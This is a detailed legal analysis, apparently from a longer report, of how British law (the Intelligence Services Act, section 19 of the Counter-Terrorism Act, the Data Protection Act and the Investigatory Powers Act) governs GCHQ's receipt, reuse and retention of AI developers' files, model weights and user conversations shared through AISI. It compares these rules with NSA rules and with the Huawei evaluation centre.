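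Developers also have some leverage, because the NSA wants every model. An agency that badly needs a model will tolerate terms that it would reject from a company it could easily replace. In April, weeks after the government labeled Anthropic a security risk, White House officials were discussing with the company how to work together on Mythos. The district court said the government had offered no evidence to explain this.

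A developer could also ask for terms that meet the NSA's stronger objections. For example, the agreement could restrict only documents the company has marked, let the agency use anything it learned independently, and allow emergency use for defense if the NSA informs the company afterwards. It would need a fixed deletion date and written certification that the agency had complied. It would also have to cover anything staff built from the documents, because the NSA could otherwise delete the documents on time and keep tools based on them.

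## What may GCHQ receive, keep and use?

GCHQ may take a developer's trade secrets from anyone who has them and keep them with no fixed time limit. A British statute expressly allows it to use them for both defense and spying, even if it first obtained them for defense. The NSA's rules don't prevent defenders from passing a file to spies, but they don't expressly allow it either. In both countries, the law protects the engineers' names more than their methods.

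### GCHQ's two functions

Section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ two functions, one of which is spying. This function lets GCHQ monitor, make use of or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions and the equipment that produces them. GCHQ may also obtain and provide information from those sources and from encrypted material. All computers produce such emissions, so the function covers hacking as well as interception. The words "make use of" were not in the original Act but were in it by February 2017.

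GCHQ's other function is to advise and assist on languages, cryptography and other matters "relating to the protection of information". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does much of this work. GCHQ may help the armed forces, the government and, when it thinks this appropriate, any other organization or person in Britain or abroad.

GCHQ may spy only:

- in the interests of national security, particularly the government's defense and foreign policies
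- in the interests of Britain's economic well-being, in relation to the actions or intentions of people outside the British Islands
- to support the prevention or detection of serious crime.

These purposes do not restrict the protective function, and they give American developers no special status. Executive Order 12333 has separate rules for information about Americans, but the British Act has no equivalent for British companies or those of an ally. Anthropic and OpenAI are both run from outside the British Islands, so their plans could fall under the economic purpose.

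Section 4 requires GCHQ's Director to have arrangements ensuring that the agency obtains information only so far as "necessary for the proper discharge of its functions". GCHQ may disclose information only so far as necessary for those functions or for criminal proceedings.

This test is easy to meet because the functions are broad. Suppose a developer has written a technical file explaining how its model's safeguards work. The file would meet the test if the NCSC needed it to advise hospitals that use the model, or if GCHQ's intelligence staff needed it to get past the safeguards of a model that a foreign ministry uses.

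The test might exclude some of what the AI Security Institute (AISI) learns. AISI's work covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to a 2025 ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. A finding that a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus has little to do with protecting information, so the NCSC would struggle to explain why it needed the details. The intelligence staff might still want them, to help recognize a plot to grow such a virus in intercepted messages.

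The Director's duty covers obtaining and disclosing information but does not mention keeping or using it. The Act therefore sets no deadline for GCHQ to delete a developer's file, whereas the NSA's manual sets a five-year deadline for deleting the names in such a file.

### The information gateway

Section 19 of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* applies to all the work of Britain's three main intelligence services, not only their work on terrorism. Lawyers call a provision like this a gateway because it lets information pass despite rules that would otherwise keep it confidential.

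Under section 19(1) of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008*, anyone may disclose information to an intelligence service for any of its functions. Under section 19(6), such a disclosure does not breach a duty of confidence owed by the person who makes it, or any other restriction on disclosure, "however imposed". Section 21 confirms that section 19 covers both of GCHQ's functions.

Section 19(2) of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* matters most for evaluation material. It lets a service use information obtained for one of its functions in connection with any of the others, which is close to the opposite of a purpose limitation. GCHQ can therefore use what it learns while protecting British networks to help it attack foreign ones. The Act's official explanatory notes describe the rule without suggesting that the service needs permission from the person who supplied the information.

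Section 20 limits the gateway. It preserves the Director's duty on necessity and does not authorize disclosures that data protection law or certain parts of the Investigatory Powers Act prohibit. The gateway is also voluntary, so AISI can refuse a request from GCHQ.

In practice, a public body might ask an intelligence service few questions before disclosing information. HMRC, Britain's tax authority, has a strict duty to keep taxpayers' affairs confidential. Its staff manual, *Information disclosure Gateways with other government departments*, explains that under section 19 staff can disclose what an intelligence service requests after receiving a "basic explanation" of why it needs the information. AISI may be more careful, but the statute does not require it to be.

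### From AISI to GCHQ's intelligence staff

Suppose that in October 2026 an American developer gives AISI its file on safeguards. The file names six engineers. AISI asks the NCSC for advice on the file, and the NCSC shows it to colleagues who spy on foreign networks.

| Step | What permits it | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gives the file to AISI | The developer's consent | Any terms they agreed; data protection law for the names |
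| AISI gives it to the NCSC | Section 19(1) | The file must be necessary for one of GCHQ's functions; data protection law for the names |
| The NCSC gives it to GCHQ's intelligence staff | Section 19(2) | Spying must serve one of the three permitted purposes; data protection law for the names |
| GCHQ gives it to the NSA | Section 19(5) | Disclosure must be necessary for GCHQ's functions; data protection law for the names |

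The third step takes place inside a single organization. *Scope and key definitions*, a guide from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes the NCSC as part of GCHQ. GCHQ has therefore already obtained the file when the NCSC receives it, so the Director's duty on obtaining information does not apply again. None of these statutes requires anyone to tell the developer about any of the transfers.

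If the intelligence staff wanted to use the file to break into a foreign ministry's computers, they would normally need a warrant for the break-in, though they would not need one to read the file.

No public evidence shows that GCHQ's intelligence staff have received a developer's file in this way, although Axios reported in April that GCHQ had access to Anthropic's Mythos through AISI. The organizations have good reasons to exchange material. The Cabinet Office says they are working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists GCHQ, the NCSC and AISI (under its earlier name) as partners in another research program. The minister Pat McFadden said when he announced that program in 2024 that AI offered intelligence agencies opportunities "to collect, analyse, and produce more useful intelligence", according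 to Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead with new AI security*.

There is a sensible case for section 19(2), because a strict purpose limitation might delay the investigation of a threat. If a test showed that hackers working for a foreign government could use a model to shut down a power station, the NCSC would want GCHQ's intelligence staff to find out whether anyone was trying. But Parliament could have allowed reuse for such investigations without allowing GCHQ to reuse everything for all its work.

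The developer may worry more about a competitor than about spies. The NCSC may advise any company on protecting its AI models, and its advice to a British competitor may be better if it explains a technique from the American developer's file. Section 19(5) would allow this disclosure if it were necessary for the advice, and section 19(6) would protect GCHQ from a claim for breach of confidence. The NCSC could usually give useful advice without revealing the technique, so the necessity requirement limits disclosure here more than it does inside GCHQ.

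### The engineers' names

The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains a purpose limitation for the intelligence services. Under section 87, GCHQ must collect personal data for a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose, and must not process it in a way incompatible with that purpose. But section 87(3) allows processing for another purpose if that processing is authorized by law, necessary and proportionate.

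The ICO's *Principles* says a new purpose is likely to be incompatible with the original if it is very different, would be unexpected, or would have an unjustified effect on the person. Most engineers would not expect a foreign spy agency to study their file, but this may not help them, because the guide says the intelligence services can generally process data where their statutory functions require it. Section 19(2) of the Counter-Terrorism Act also supports GCHQ's authority to reuse the file. GCHQ would still have to justify using the engineers' names. Its staff need to know how a safeguard works to exploit it, but they rarely need to know who designed it.

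Section 90 of the Act, in the part titled *Intelligence services processing* (2018), forbids GCHQ to keep personal data for longer than is necessary for the purpose of processing it. The Act sets no maximum period. According to the ICO's guide, a service may sometimes keep data it has no immediate use for, but must be able to justify doing so and must not keep data indiscriminately. So GCHQ might have to remove the six names from the file but could keep the explanation of how the safeguards work.

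Section 110 of *Intelligence services processing* exempts GCHQ from most of the data protection principles, and from upholding the rights of the people whose data it processes, when national security requires it. GCHQ must still have a lawful basis for processing the data and keep it secure.

The ICO's *Exemptions* explains that "required" means reasonably necessary and that a service must decide case by case whether the exemption is required. There must be a real possibility that following a rule would adversely affect national security, but the service need not prove that it would cause immediate harm. A Cabinet minister or one of the government's senior law officers can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that the exemption applies. The ICO's *Section 111 Data Protection Act 2018 Certificate of the Secretary of State* (2024) is such a certificate for MI5, the domestic security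 service. Under the previous Act, ministers' certificates exempted the services from the purpose principle but not from the storage principle.

If an engineer asked whether GCHQ had her name, the agency could probably refuse to confirm or deny it. It would be harder for GCHQ to show that national security required it to keep all six engineers' names for 20 years.

None of this protects the company's secrets, because these rules cover only personal data, which is information about identifiable living people. A training method is not personal data, and neither is a company's name, although the American rules do protect the name. The British rules do, however, protect people of every nationality, so the American engineers have the same rights as British ones.

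Model weights are a harder case because they can contain details from the training data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the European Union's regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. That opinion does not bind Britain, but if a British court agreed with it, Part 4 would apply to weights GCHQ held, at least to the extent that someone could extract personal details from them.

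The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not add a stricter limit on reuse. Part 5, *Data protection and privacy*, lets an intelligence service and certain other authorities, mainly in law enforcement, be jointly responsible for personal data under the data protection rules for intelligence services. Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a law firm's guide, dates the change to November 17, 2025. A minister must first designate the processing as required for national security. Each designation lasts up to five years and cannot cover transfers abroad, and the minister must review it every year.

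Hansard (2025), the record of debates in Parliament, reports a minister explaining that the change restored an arrangement allowed under the Data Protection Act 1998. The change would matter to AISI only if ministers made its department an eligible authority. There is no public evidence of such an arrangement, and AISI does not need one to use the gateway.

### Leaks

The law restricts leaks more tightly than reuse. The European Court of Human Rights noted in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that members of the intelligence services commit a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989 if they disclose security or intelligence information from their work without lawful authority. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. GCHQ is outside the Freedom of Information Act 2000, so a competitor cannot use that Act to request the developer's file.

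The government's *Factsheet 4 intelligence services processing* (2018) argues that vetting, handling restrictions and limits on computer access already provide strong protection for data. These controls make employees less likely to sell the data or open it without a reason, but they do not stop GCHQ from giving access to staff who need it for an intelligence operation.

### What an agreement can still do

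A nondisclosure agreement with AISI probably would not keep a developer's file from GCHQ, because section 19(6) overrides restrictions on disclosure "however imposed", which naturally includes those in a contract. If AISI promised never to show GCHQ the file and then broke that promise, the developer could complain to ministers but would probably lose a claim for breach.

Other promises have a better chance of working. AISI could agree to delete the file after 30 days, to read it only on the developer's computers, or to tell the developer afterwards if it gave anyone a copy. None of these forbids a disclosure to GCHQ, although AISI might be unable to tell the developer about a copy if GCHQ's interest were secret. Reading the file only on the developer's computers is the most useful promise because AISI would have no copy to pass on, though its staff could still describe what they read.

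The developer would need to make sure the document was a contract. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a memorandum of understanding for its research with Google DeepMind, and the government's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding. The terms on which AISI gets models before release are not public.

A direct promise from GCHQ to use the file only for testing would be better than a promise from AISI. Section 19(2) permits reuse but does not require it, so GCHQ could agree not to use that permission. The government might later argue that it could not bind itself by such a promise. In *The Amphitrite* (1921), Swedish shipowners sent a ship to Britain during the First World War after officials promised to let it leave. The officials then refused to let it go, and the court held that the government could not by contract restrict its future freedom to act in matters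 concerning the welfare of the state. Lawyers have criticized the decision, and the government is normally bound by its commercial contracts. But a promise not to use something for intelligence is closer to the promise about the ship than to a commercial contract.

Even if a developer won a civil claim, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 would prevent the court from issuing an injunction against the Crown or ordering it to return property. The court could award damages and declare the developer's rights. Governments usually obey such declarations, so the developer would be somewhat better off than an American one, which would normally get only money for a broken contract.

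### Breach of confidence

Without section 19, English law would protect the developer quite well. A person who receives information in confidence generally may not use it for another purpose without permission. The same duty binds later recipients who know the information is confidential. The duty covers use as well as disclosure, unlike the American Trade Secrets Act, which covers only disclosure.

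The Supreme Court applied this principle to a public body in *Ingenious Media v. HMRC* (2016). A senior tax official had told journalists about the tax affairs of a film-investment company and its founder, hoping for better relations with the press and perhaps some useful information. The tax authority defended the disclosures under a statute that allowed disclosure for the purposes of its functions. The court refused to read those general words widely enough to cover what the official had done. It held that a public body that receives confidential information under a legal power or public duty generally may not use it for other purposes.

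The developer could argue that a court should read section 19 just as narrowly. GCHQ would have a better answer than the tax authority did, because section 19(2) specifically allows reuse across functions and section 19(6) specifically deals with confidence. Parliament evidently considered both questions.

The developer's one remaining argument is that GCHQ took on its own duty of confidence by knowingly receiving a confidential file. Section 19(6) protects the person who makes the disclosure, in this case AISI when it gave the file to the NCSC, and does not mention any duty owed by the recipient. GCHQ would reply that using information in a way that section 19(2) permits cannot be a breach of confidence. That reply would probably succeed if the use really served one of GCHQ's functions. The developer would have a much stronger claim if, say, a GCHQ employee used the developer's training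 method to start a company.

### The right to property

The Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities, including GCHQ, to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. These include the right of people and companies to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions, under Article 1 of the Convention's first protocol.

A trade secret probably counts as a possession. In *Veolia v. Nottinghamshire County Council* (2010), a local resident used a statutory right to inspect the council's accounts to request documents about its waste contract with Veolia. The Court of Appeal treated Veolia's valuable confidential information as a possession and interpreted the right of inspection narrowly to protect it.

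In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint from people abroad whose communications British agencies might have intercepted. It rejected the objection that they were outside Britain, and held that any interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where the agencies worked. The case was about privacy and not property, but the reasoning should help an American developer whose file is at GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham if GCHQ objects that the company's property is in California.

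The state may interfere with the right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves the public interest and strikes a fair balance between the public's needs and the owner's. GCHQ would cite sections 3 and 19 as the legal basis and national security as the public interest. It could also argue that studying a secret internally leaves the owner free to use and sell it.

The developer's best argument would be about proportionality, because GCHQ could often achieve the same purpose with less information, for example by removing the training method from a file and keeping only the part about safeguards. British courts give the government a lot of freedom on national security, but they sometimes overrule it. In *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court quashed an order that shut an Iranian bank out of Britain's financial markets, because the government had not justified singling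 out that bank. A developer would have suffered a comparable commercial loss if GCHQ had given its secret to a competitor, but would find it hard to show any loss if GCHQ had only stored the file.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

GCHQ has supervised the inspection of a private company's most valuable code before. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, which sold equipment to British telephone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the UK government. The centre's staff examined Huawei's products and source code for flaws that could endanger British networks.

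Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who had British security clearances. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2013 that this amounted to a company policing itself. The government then gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments and, in 2014, set up an oversight board that GCHQ chaired and that included Huawei. The board published annual reports, and outside auditors checked every year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

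The arrangement worked as an inspection. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in how Huawei wrote software and said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library, some of them old and insecure. Huawei and the British network operators both knew about the findings.

The location is the most useful precedent for an AI developer, because GCHQ could get the technical judgment it needed from cleared people working on the company's own premises. A developer could let testers examine weights in a similar building, with a record of everything they took out.

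The centre is a weaker precedent for limits on use. The audits protected the British government from Huawei's influence over the centre, but they did not examine whether GCHQ's intelligence staff used what they learned about Huawei's products, which were also in networks in many other countries. No public evidence shows that the staff did so, but section 19(2) would have allowed it. In March 2014, Der Spiegel and The New York Times described documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that the NSA, GCHQ's closest partner, had hacked into Huawei's servers in Shenzhen. Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had copied source code there.

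Huawei also had little bargaining power, because it wanted to keep selling to British networks. In 2020 the government banned those networks from buying its new 5G equipment anyway. American AI developers have more bargaining power, because they can refuse to submit a model. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI lost early access for only 17 days in the autumn of 2026, but a developer that learned of GCHQ's use of its file and objected could withhold its next model for longer.

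## Does the Investigatory Powers Act reach a voluntary handover?

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 mostly does not reach a voluntary handover, because it mainly covers information that an agency takes without permission, and a developer that submits a model has given permission. Large sets of personal data are the exception. If a company gave GCHQ a million customers' conversations, the agency could receive them without a warrant but would need one to keep them for analysis. The Act does not protect training methods, and whether it covers model weights is unsettled.

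### What the Act regulates

Parliament passed the Act after Edward Snowden's leaks, to put into one statute the powers that British agencies had been using under several older ones, in some cases secretly. It regulates four main things:

- interception, which means obtaining the content of communications in transit or while a communications system is storing them
- equipment interference, or hacking
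- communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said
- bulk personal datasets, which are sets of personal data mostly about people of no intelligence interest.

The most intrusive powers require a warrant from a minister and approval from a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge. The Home Office calls this the "double lock" in a ministerial statement, *Implementation of the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (UK Parliament, 2025). In urgent cases, the commissioner can review the warrant after it is issued.

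### The duty to destroy

GCHQ must destroy material it obtains under a warrant once it no longer has a good reason to keep it. This duty is in section 53 of the Act for targeted interception, section 129 for targeted hacking, section 150 for bulk interception and section 191 for bulk hacking. Under each section, the agency must also limit the number of copies, and the number of people who see them, to the minimum necessary.

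The duty applies only when there are no longer any "relevant grounds" for keeping the material, and grounds remain if the material is likely to become necessary for national security. GCHQ could therefore keep a useful file for decades, though it would still have to be able to explain why.

These sections cover only material obtained under a warrant, so none of them applies to a file that a company hands over. Suppose an American developer gives GCHQ its technical file on safeguards, and GCHQ also copies the file, under a warrant, from the server of hackers who stole it. GCHQ must destroy the copy it took from the hackers when it has no more grounds to keep it, but the Act never requires it to destroy the copy the developer provided.

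### Consent to interception

As under FISA, an agency that receives a developer's email or questions the developer's model is a party to the exchange, so GCHQ does not intercept anything when it does either.

Consent matters more if the developer lets GCHQ watch other people's conversations. For example, a developer that thinks a foreign competitor is copying its model might invite GCHQ to monitor suspicious accounts as they are being used. Section 44 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows interception without a warrant in two situations:

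- The sender and the intended recipient have both consented.
- Only one of them has consented, but someone has also authorized the surveillance under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 or its Scottish equivalent.

The competitor's staff will not have consented, unless a court counts accepting the developer's terms of service as consent. Whether GCHQ needs a warrant therefore depends on whether an AI company is itself a party to its users' conversations, which is also unclear in American law. If it is, GCHQ needs the company's consent and a surveillance authorization, which an official can usually grant without a judge. If the company only carries the messages, neither party has consented and GCHQ needs a warrant.

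This is stricter than FISA's rule on wire communications, which requires only one party's consent. The British rule may not help users much, though, because the offense of unlawful interception covers only interception carried out in the United Kingdom. If the developer's staff in California monitored the accounts and sent GCHQ a report, the relevant law would be American.

The Act also covers messages stored in a communications system, so copying saved conversations can be interception, but only if someone interferes with the system or monitors it. A company that exports old chats from its own archive is probably doing neither.

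The Act makes it an offense for an official to obtain communications data from a telecommunications operator without lawful authority. But the 2024 amendments confirmed that an official has lawful authority when the operator provides the data lawfully and voluntarily. If an AI company counts as an operator, these rules would cover a list of when customers logged in and from which internet addresses.

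### Consent to hacking

Under section 13 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, an intelligence service needs a warrant to hack to obtain communications, private information or equipment data if the hacking has a connection to the British Islands and the service considers that it would otherwise be an offense under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Work done from GCHQ's headquarters has that connection, wherever the target is.

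The first condition is not met if the company consents. Under the Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorized only if the person has no right to control it and no consent from someone who does. A developer controls access to its own servers, so with its permission GCHQ can test a model there without a warrant.

But consent covers only access "of the kind in question". A developer that gives testers an account for questioning its model has not agreed to let them copy the weights from the same server. Copying them anyway would be hacking the company, and GCHQ would probably need a warrant if the weights counted as private information or equipment data. The developer also cannot consent for anyone else. If GCHQ used the model to break into a hospital's computers and read its email, it would need the hospital's consent or a warrant.

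Section 13 applies only to the intelligence services, so it does not cover AISI, which must still obey the Computer Misuse Act.

### Bulk personal datasets

Only Part 7 of the Act can apply to a voluntary handover. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee revealed in March 2015 that the agencies were keeping large datasets about people who were mostly of no interest to them. In 2016 the tribunal that hears complaints about the agencies ruled that this had violated the right to privacy until the government admitted to the practice. The agencies had obtained some of the datasets from other organizations without needing a warrant, so rules about interception and hacking would not have covered them. Part 7 instead regulates keeping and examining the data.

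Under section 199 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, an intelligence service retains a bulk personal dataset if:

- it obtains a set of information that includes personal data about "a number of individuals"
- most of them are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the service
- after an initial examination, it keeps the set for the purpose of its functions
- it holds the set, or is going to hold it, electronically for analysis.

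This definition does not depend on how the service got the data. The Home Office's code of practice, *Intelligence services’ retention and use of bulk personal datasets* (2025), expressly includes data that a service received under its general powers to obtain information, and data that arrived unsolicited. It excludes data that a service obtained under one of the Act's other warrants, because that warrant's rules already apply.

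Suppose that on November 2, 2026, the American developer sends GCHQ 200,000 customer conversations because it suspects that some customers are copying its model. A week later, a GCHQ official realizes that most of these customers are of no interest. Under section 220, in *Bulk personal dataset warrants*, GCHQ has six months from then to carry out an initial examination and decide whether to keep the set. It would have had three months if the set had been created in Britain.

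The six months start when the official forms that belief, not when the files arrive. The code says the agency may first have to decrypt a set, translate it or separate it from a larger one. An encrypted set could therefore sit at GCHQ for a long time before any time limit began, much as it could at the NSA.

During the examination, GCHQ may look at the conversations only to decide whether and how to keep them. It may also prepare them for its computer systems so that analysts can start as soon as they have a warrant, but it may not use them in an investigation.

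GCHQ may also delete the records of people who are of no interest to it and keep the rest, which matters a great deal for a company worried about copying. If 300 of the accounts seem to belong to a foreign government's laboratory, GCHQ can put those into a smaller set. Because most of the people in that set are of interest, it is not a bulk personal dataset, and analysts can use it without a Part 7 warrant, even while the agency decides what to do with the other accounts. If the developer had picked out the 300 accounts itself and sent only those, Part 7 would never have applied. A sensible developer would probably do this, so the dataset rules may not cover the most likely handover of user records.

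### Getting a warrant, and renewing it

To keep the full 200,000 conversations, GCHQ must apply to a minister, normally the Foreign Secretary. The minister must decide that keeping them is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for Britain's economic well-being where that is relevant to national security. The minister must also decide that keeping them is proportionate, which includes considering whether GCHQ could get the same information less intrusively. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews the minister's conclusions.

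There are two kinds of warrant. A class warrant covers many similar datasets, such as travel records. A specific warrant covers one dataset, and GCHQ must apply for one if the set contains:

- "protected data", which is roughly private information that does more than identify someone or make a system work
- health records
- a substantial proportion of sensitive personal data, such as data about people's health, religion or politics
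- anything that raises novel or contentious issues.

A warrant lasts for 12 months. The minister can renew it in its last 30 days, again with a judge's approval, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. For each renewal, GCHQ has to report how valuable the data has been and explain why keeping it is still necessary and proportionate. The NSA, by comparison, may keep volunteered information about Americans for five years while it decides whether the information qualifies for permanent retention.

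The warrant also limits why analysts may look at the data. They may select it only for "operational purposes" listed in the warrant, which have to be more detailed than "national security". This does little to narrow what they may look for, because the code says a warrant application should list the full range of the agency's purposes except in exceptional circumstances. And once an analyst has selected something for a listed purpose, GCHQ may use it for any of its statutory purposes if that is necessary and proportionate. For example, a developer might supply a conversation to help catch a copycat, and GCHQ could then use it for an unrelated purpose.

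### User conversations

User conversations fit the definition more clearly than anything else a developer might hand over. They contain personal data, most of the users are of no interest to a spy agency, and GCHQ would probably keep them only to analyze them.

They would also fall under the strictest rules. If a dataset appears to contain the contents of letters, emails or other documents, the code requires the agency to assume that it includes protected data and to apply for a specific warrant. The minister will ordinarily add a condition that analysts must get written approval from the minister and a judge before they select such contents by searching for someone known to be in the British Islands. Customers elsewhere, such as in Ohio, would have only the ordinary safeguards.

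Many people ask chatbots about their illnesses. Their questions would be sensitive personal data but not "health records", because the Act uses that term only for records made by a health professional and obtained from the health service or someone acting for it.

The Act sets no minimum size for a bulk personal dataset, and its phrase "a number of individuals" could in theory mean six. On that reading, the developer's technical file would qualify, since it names six engineers of no interest to GCHQ. But the code describes these datasets as typically "very large" and impossible to process by hand, which suggests that the file would not qualify. A sample of 50 conversations would be a closer case, because GCHQ would be keeping it for what the users had said.

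### Training data

Training data fits the definition nearly as well. A set of web text mentions millions of people, very few of them of interest to GCHQ. If GCHQ kept a copy to check for deliberately planted misleading text, the agency would be holding the set electronically for analysis.

The definition requires only that a set "includes" personal data, so a training set can meet it even if some of the data, such as computer code or chemical formulas, is not personal. It is less clear which rules apply, because the 2024 amendments created a lighter regime for data that is not very private. A collection of news articles could fall under that regime, but a collection of customers' past conversations, which some companies also use for training, should not.

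### Weights that may have memorized people

Weights are the hardest case, and Parliament did not have them in mind when it wrote the definition in 2016.

The argument for including model weights is again that models can repeat personal details from their training data, so the weights must contain those details in some form. The weights would then be a set of information that includes personal data, and nearly all the people in it would be of no interest to GCHQ. An analyst can also ask a model about named people, much like searching a database.

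GCHQ would answer that weights are closer to a program than to a set of information about people. Nobody can look up an individual in the file, and no one knows how many people a model has memorized information about. The agency might have a better argument from the requirement that it hold the set "for analysis". If it keeps a model to write code or look for software flaws, it uses the model to analyze other things, not what the model has memorized about anyone.

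That last point suggests that the answer might depend on what GCHQ does with the weights. If its staff tried to extract personal details from a model, it would be hard to deny that they were analyzing a set of personal data. The details they extracted and saved could also form a new bulk personal dataset, whether or not the weights themselves were one.

The practical consequences support GCHQ's view. Open models, which anyone can download, have also memorized information about people. If all weights were bulk personal datasets, GCHQ would need an authorization for every open model it kept for analysis, including the Chinese ones it has good reason to study. A court would probably hesitate to reach that result, although the lighter regime would now make it less burdensome. The best guess is that a general-purpose model kept for ordinary uses falls outside Part 7, but the answer is much less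 certain for a model trained heavily on private conversations.

Even if weights did count, the warrant would protect the people in the training data but give the developer no right to get its model back. Neither a minister nor a judge would have to ask whether the developer had lent the weights only for a test.

### What changed in 2024

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* extended Part 7 warrants from 6 months to 12. It also added Part 7A, for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, and Part 7B, for datasets that an agency examines on somebody else's computers without taking a copy. *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1 and Transitional Provisions)* regulations brought Part 7A into force on October 14, 2024. In March 2025, after a public consultation, the government laid eight new or revised codes of practice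 before Parliament. The revised Part 7 code was in force by June 6, according to the Home Office's *Retention and use of bulk personal datasets*, and the codes for Parts 7A and 7B appeared the same day.

| | Part 7 | Part 7A | Part 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Bulk personal datasets that the agency keeps | The same, if people have little or no expectation of privacy | Datasets that stay with a company or another body |
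| Who authorizes it | A minister | The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head | A minister |
| What a judge reviews | Necessity, proportionality and operational purposes | Only whether the data is private enough to need Part 7 | Necessity and proportionality |
| What it must be necessary for | National security, serious crime or related economic interests | Any function of the agency | The same as Part 7 |
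| Time for a first look | Three or six months | Three or six months | No fixed limit |
| How long it lasts | 12 months, renewable | 12 months, renewable | 12 months, renewable |

Under Part 7A, the head of GCHQ can create a "category authorization" for a type of dataset if a Judicial Commissioner approves the authorization. Officials can then authorize each new dataset of that type without going back to a judge. For example, a category for published news articles would let GCHQ add a new collection of them this way.

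### Machine learning and the lighter regime

The government's argument for Part 7A was partly about AI. David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, reviewed the 2016 Act in 2023 and recommended a lighter regime. The agencies had told him they needed large and varied datasets to train machine-learning models, and that Part 7 made them treat a public dataset that any student could download almost like a stolen list of bank accounts. Universities and companies could use the same data immediately, while an agency needed a minister and a judge to approve its use.

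The argument is convincing for an encyclopedia or old newspapers, but weaker for social media posts and photographs, which people may publish without expecting a spy agency to collect them. While the bill was in Parliament, Big Brother Watch and other civil-liberties groups objected that "low or no" expectation of privacy was too vague and could let the agencies gather this kind of material in bulk. Some case law supported them. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that even public information can be part of someone's private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it.

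Under the Home Office's code for Part 7A, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), an official applies the test by considering the nature of the data, whether people made it public themselves, whether an editor checked it, how widely known it is, and how much others have used it. Wide use in data science counts toward the lighter regime, which should help GCHQ with the public collections of web text that many developers train on. The code also allows for the possibility that a very large dataset may contain a small amount of more private data that nobody has found. If an analyst finds some, the agency must stop using that part and either delete it or apply for a Part 7 warrant.

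Under the most debatable part of the code, some data that would not ordinarily qualify for Part 7A may qualify if GCHQ will use it only to develop its capabilities, for example by "building and testing machine learning models". The reasoning seems to be that a person loses less privacy when a computer learns patterns from her data than when an analyst reads it. This is often true, but models can memorize their training data, so an analyst who later uses the model might still see her details.

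This part of the code has both benefits and drawbacks for an AI developer. It could make it easier for GCHQ to train its own models on the developer's training data, which the developer might have wanted to prevent. Under the Act, only the privacy of the people in the data matters, so the developer's investment in collecting it is irrelevant.

Part 7A does, however, contain a purpose limitation, which the developer could not find in the rest of the Act. If a category authorization describes its datasets by their use, such as research and capability development, GCHQ may not use them for anything else without a separate authorization. GCHQ chooses when to accept this limitation, though, and can apply to have it lifted.

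### Data that stays with the company

Part 7B could apply when a developer keeps its customers' conversations on its own servers and lets GCHQ search them there. GCHQ needs a warrant if it arranged the access directly with the company and that access is not generally available. It does not need one for a subscription that anyone can buy, but under *Intelligence services' use of third party bulk personal datasets* (2025), the Part 7B code, it may need one if the company lets it see more than other customers can.

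If weights were a bulk personal dataset, GCHQ might also need a warrant to question an unreleased or unfiltered model about people during testing, because access to such a model is not for sale. This could apply even if the weights never left California. The drafters probably did not foresee this, and the doubts about whether weights are a dataset apply here too.

GCHQ may first inspect a dataset to see what it contains and whether it would be useful. The Act sets no deadline for this, but under the code the inspection should happen as soon as reasonably practicable and involve as few people as possible. Officials can run some of the data through GCHQ's own systems to judge its value, but they need a warrant to use the dataset for an investigation.

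A larger gap is that the regime covers only electronic access by an intelligence service, so it does not apply when a company's employee searches the data and tells GCHQ what she found. Nor would it apply if AISI's staff searched a developer's conversations for signs of foreign hackers and briefed GCHQ on the results, because GCHQ would not have examined the dataset. GCHQ would need a warrant only if AISI gave it direct access or sent it enough of the data to make a bulk personal dataset of its own.

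### The same conversations in Britain and America

The Investigatory Powers Act and FISA both regulate how agencies take information much more than what they do with information they are given. Neither protects an AI developer that voluntarily hands over a description of its safeguards.

The main difference is in the dataset rules. If the developer gave its 200,000 conversations to the NSA instead, the surveillance court would have no role. In Britain, GCHQ would need a warrant whether the developer sent the conversations, AISI passed them on or the NSA shared them. The only datasets outside these rules are those GCHQ took under one of the Act's other warrants, and a minister can move even those into Part 7 with a judge's approval.

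The British rules cover data about large numbers of people, though, so they may not protect someone named in a short document. In Britain, the six engineers named in the developer's technical file would have to rely on data protection law, whereas the NSA's manual, where it applies, covers even a single name.

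## Who checks, and can a company enforce the limits?

Several American officials can find out what the NSA did with a company's documents, but almost nobody outside the agency's chain of command can order it to delete them. A British tribunal can examine GCHQ's files in secret and order the agency to destroy what it holds. But the tribunal must apply laws that let GCHQ do most of what a company would complain about.

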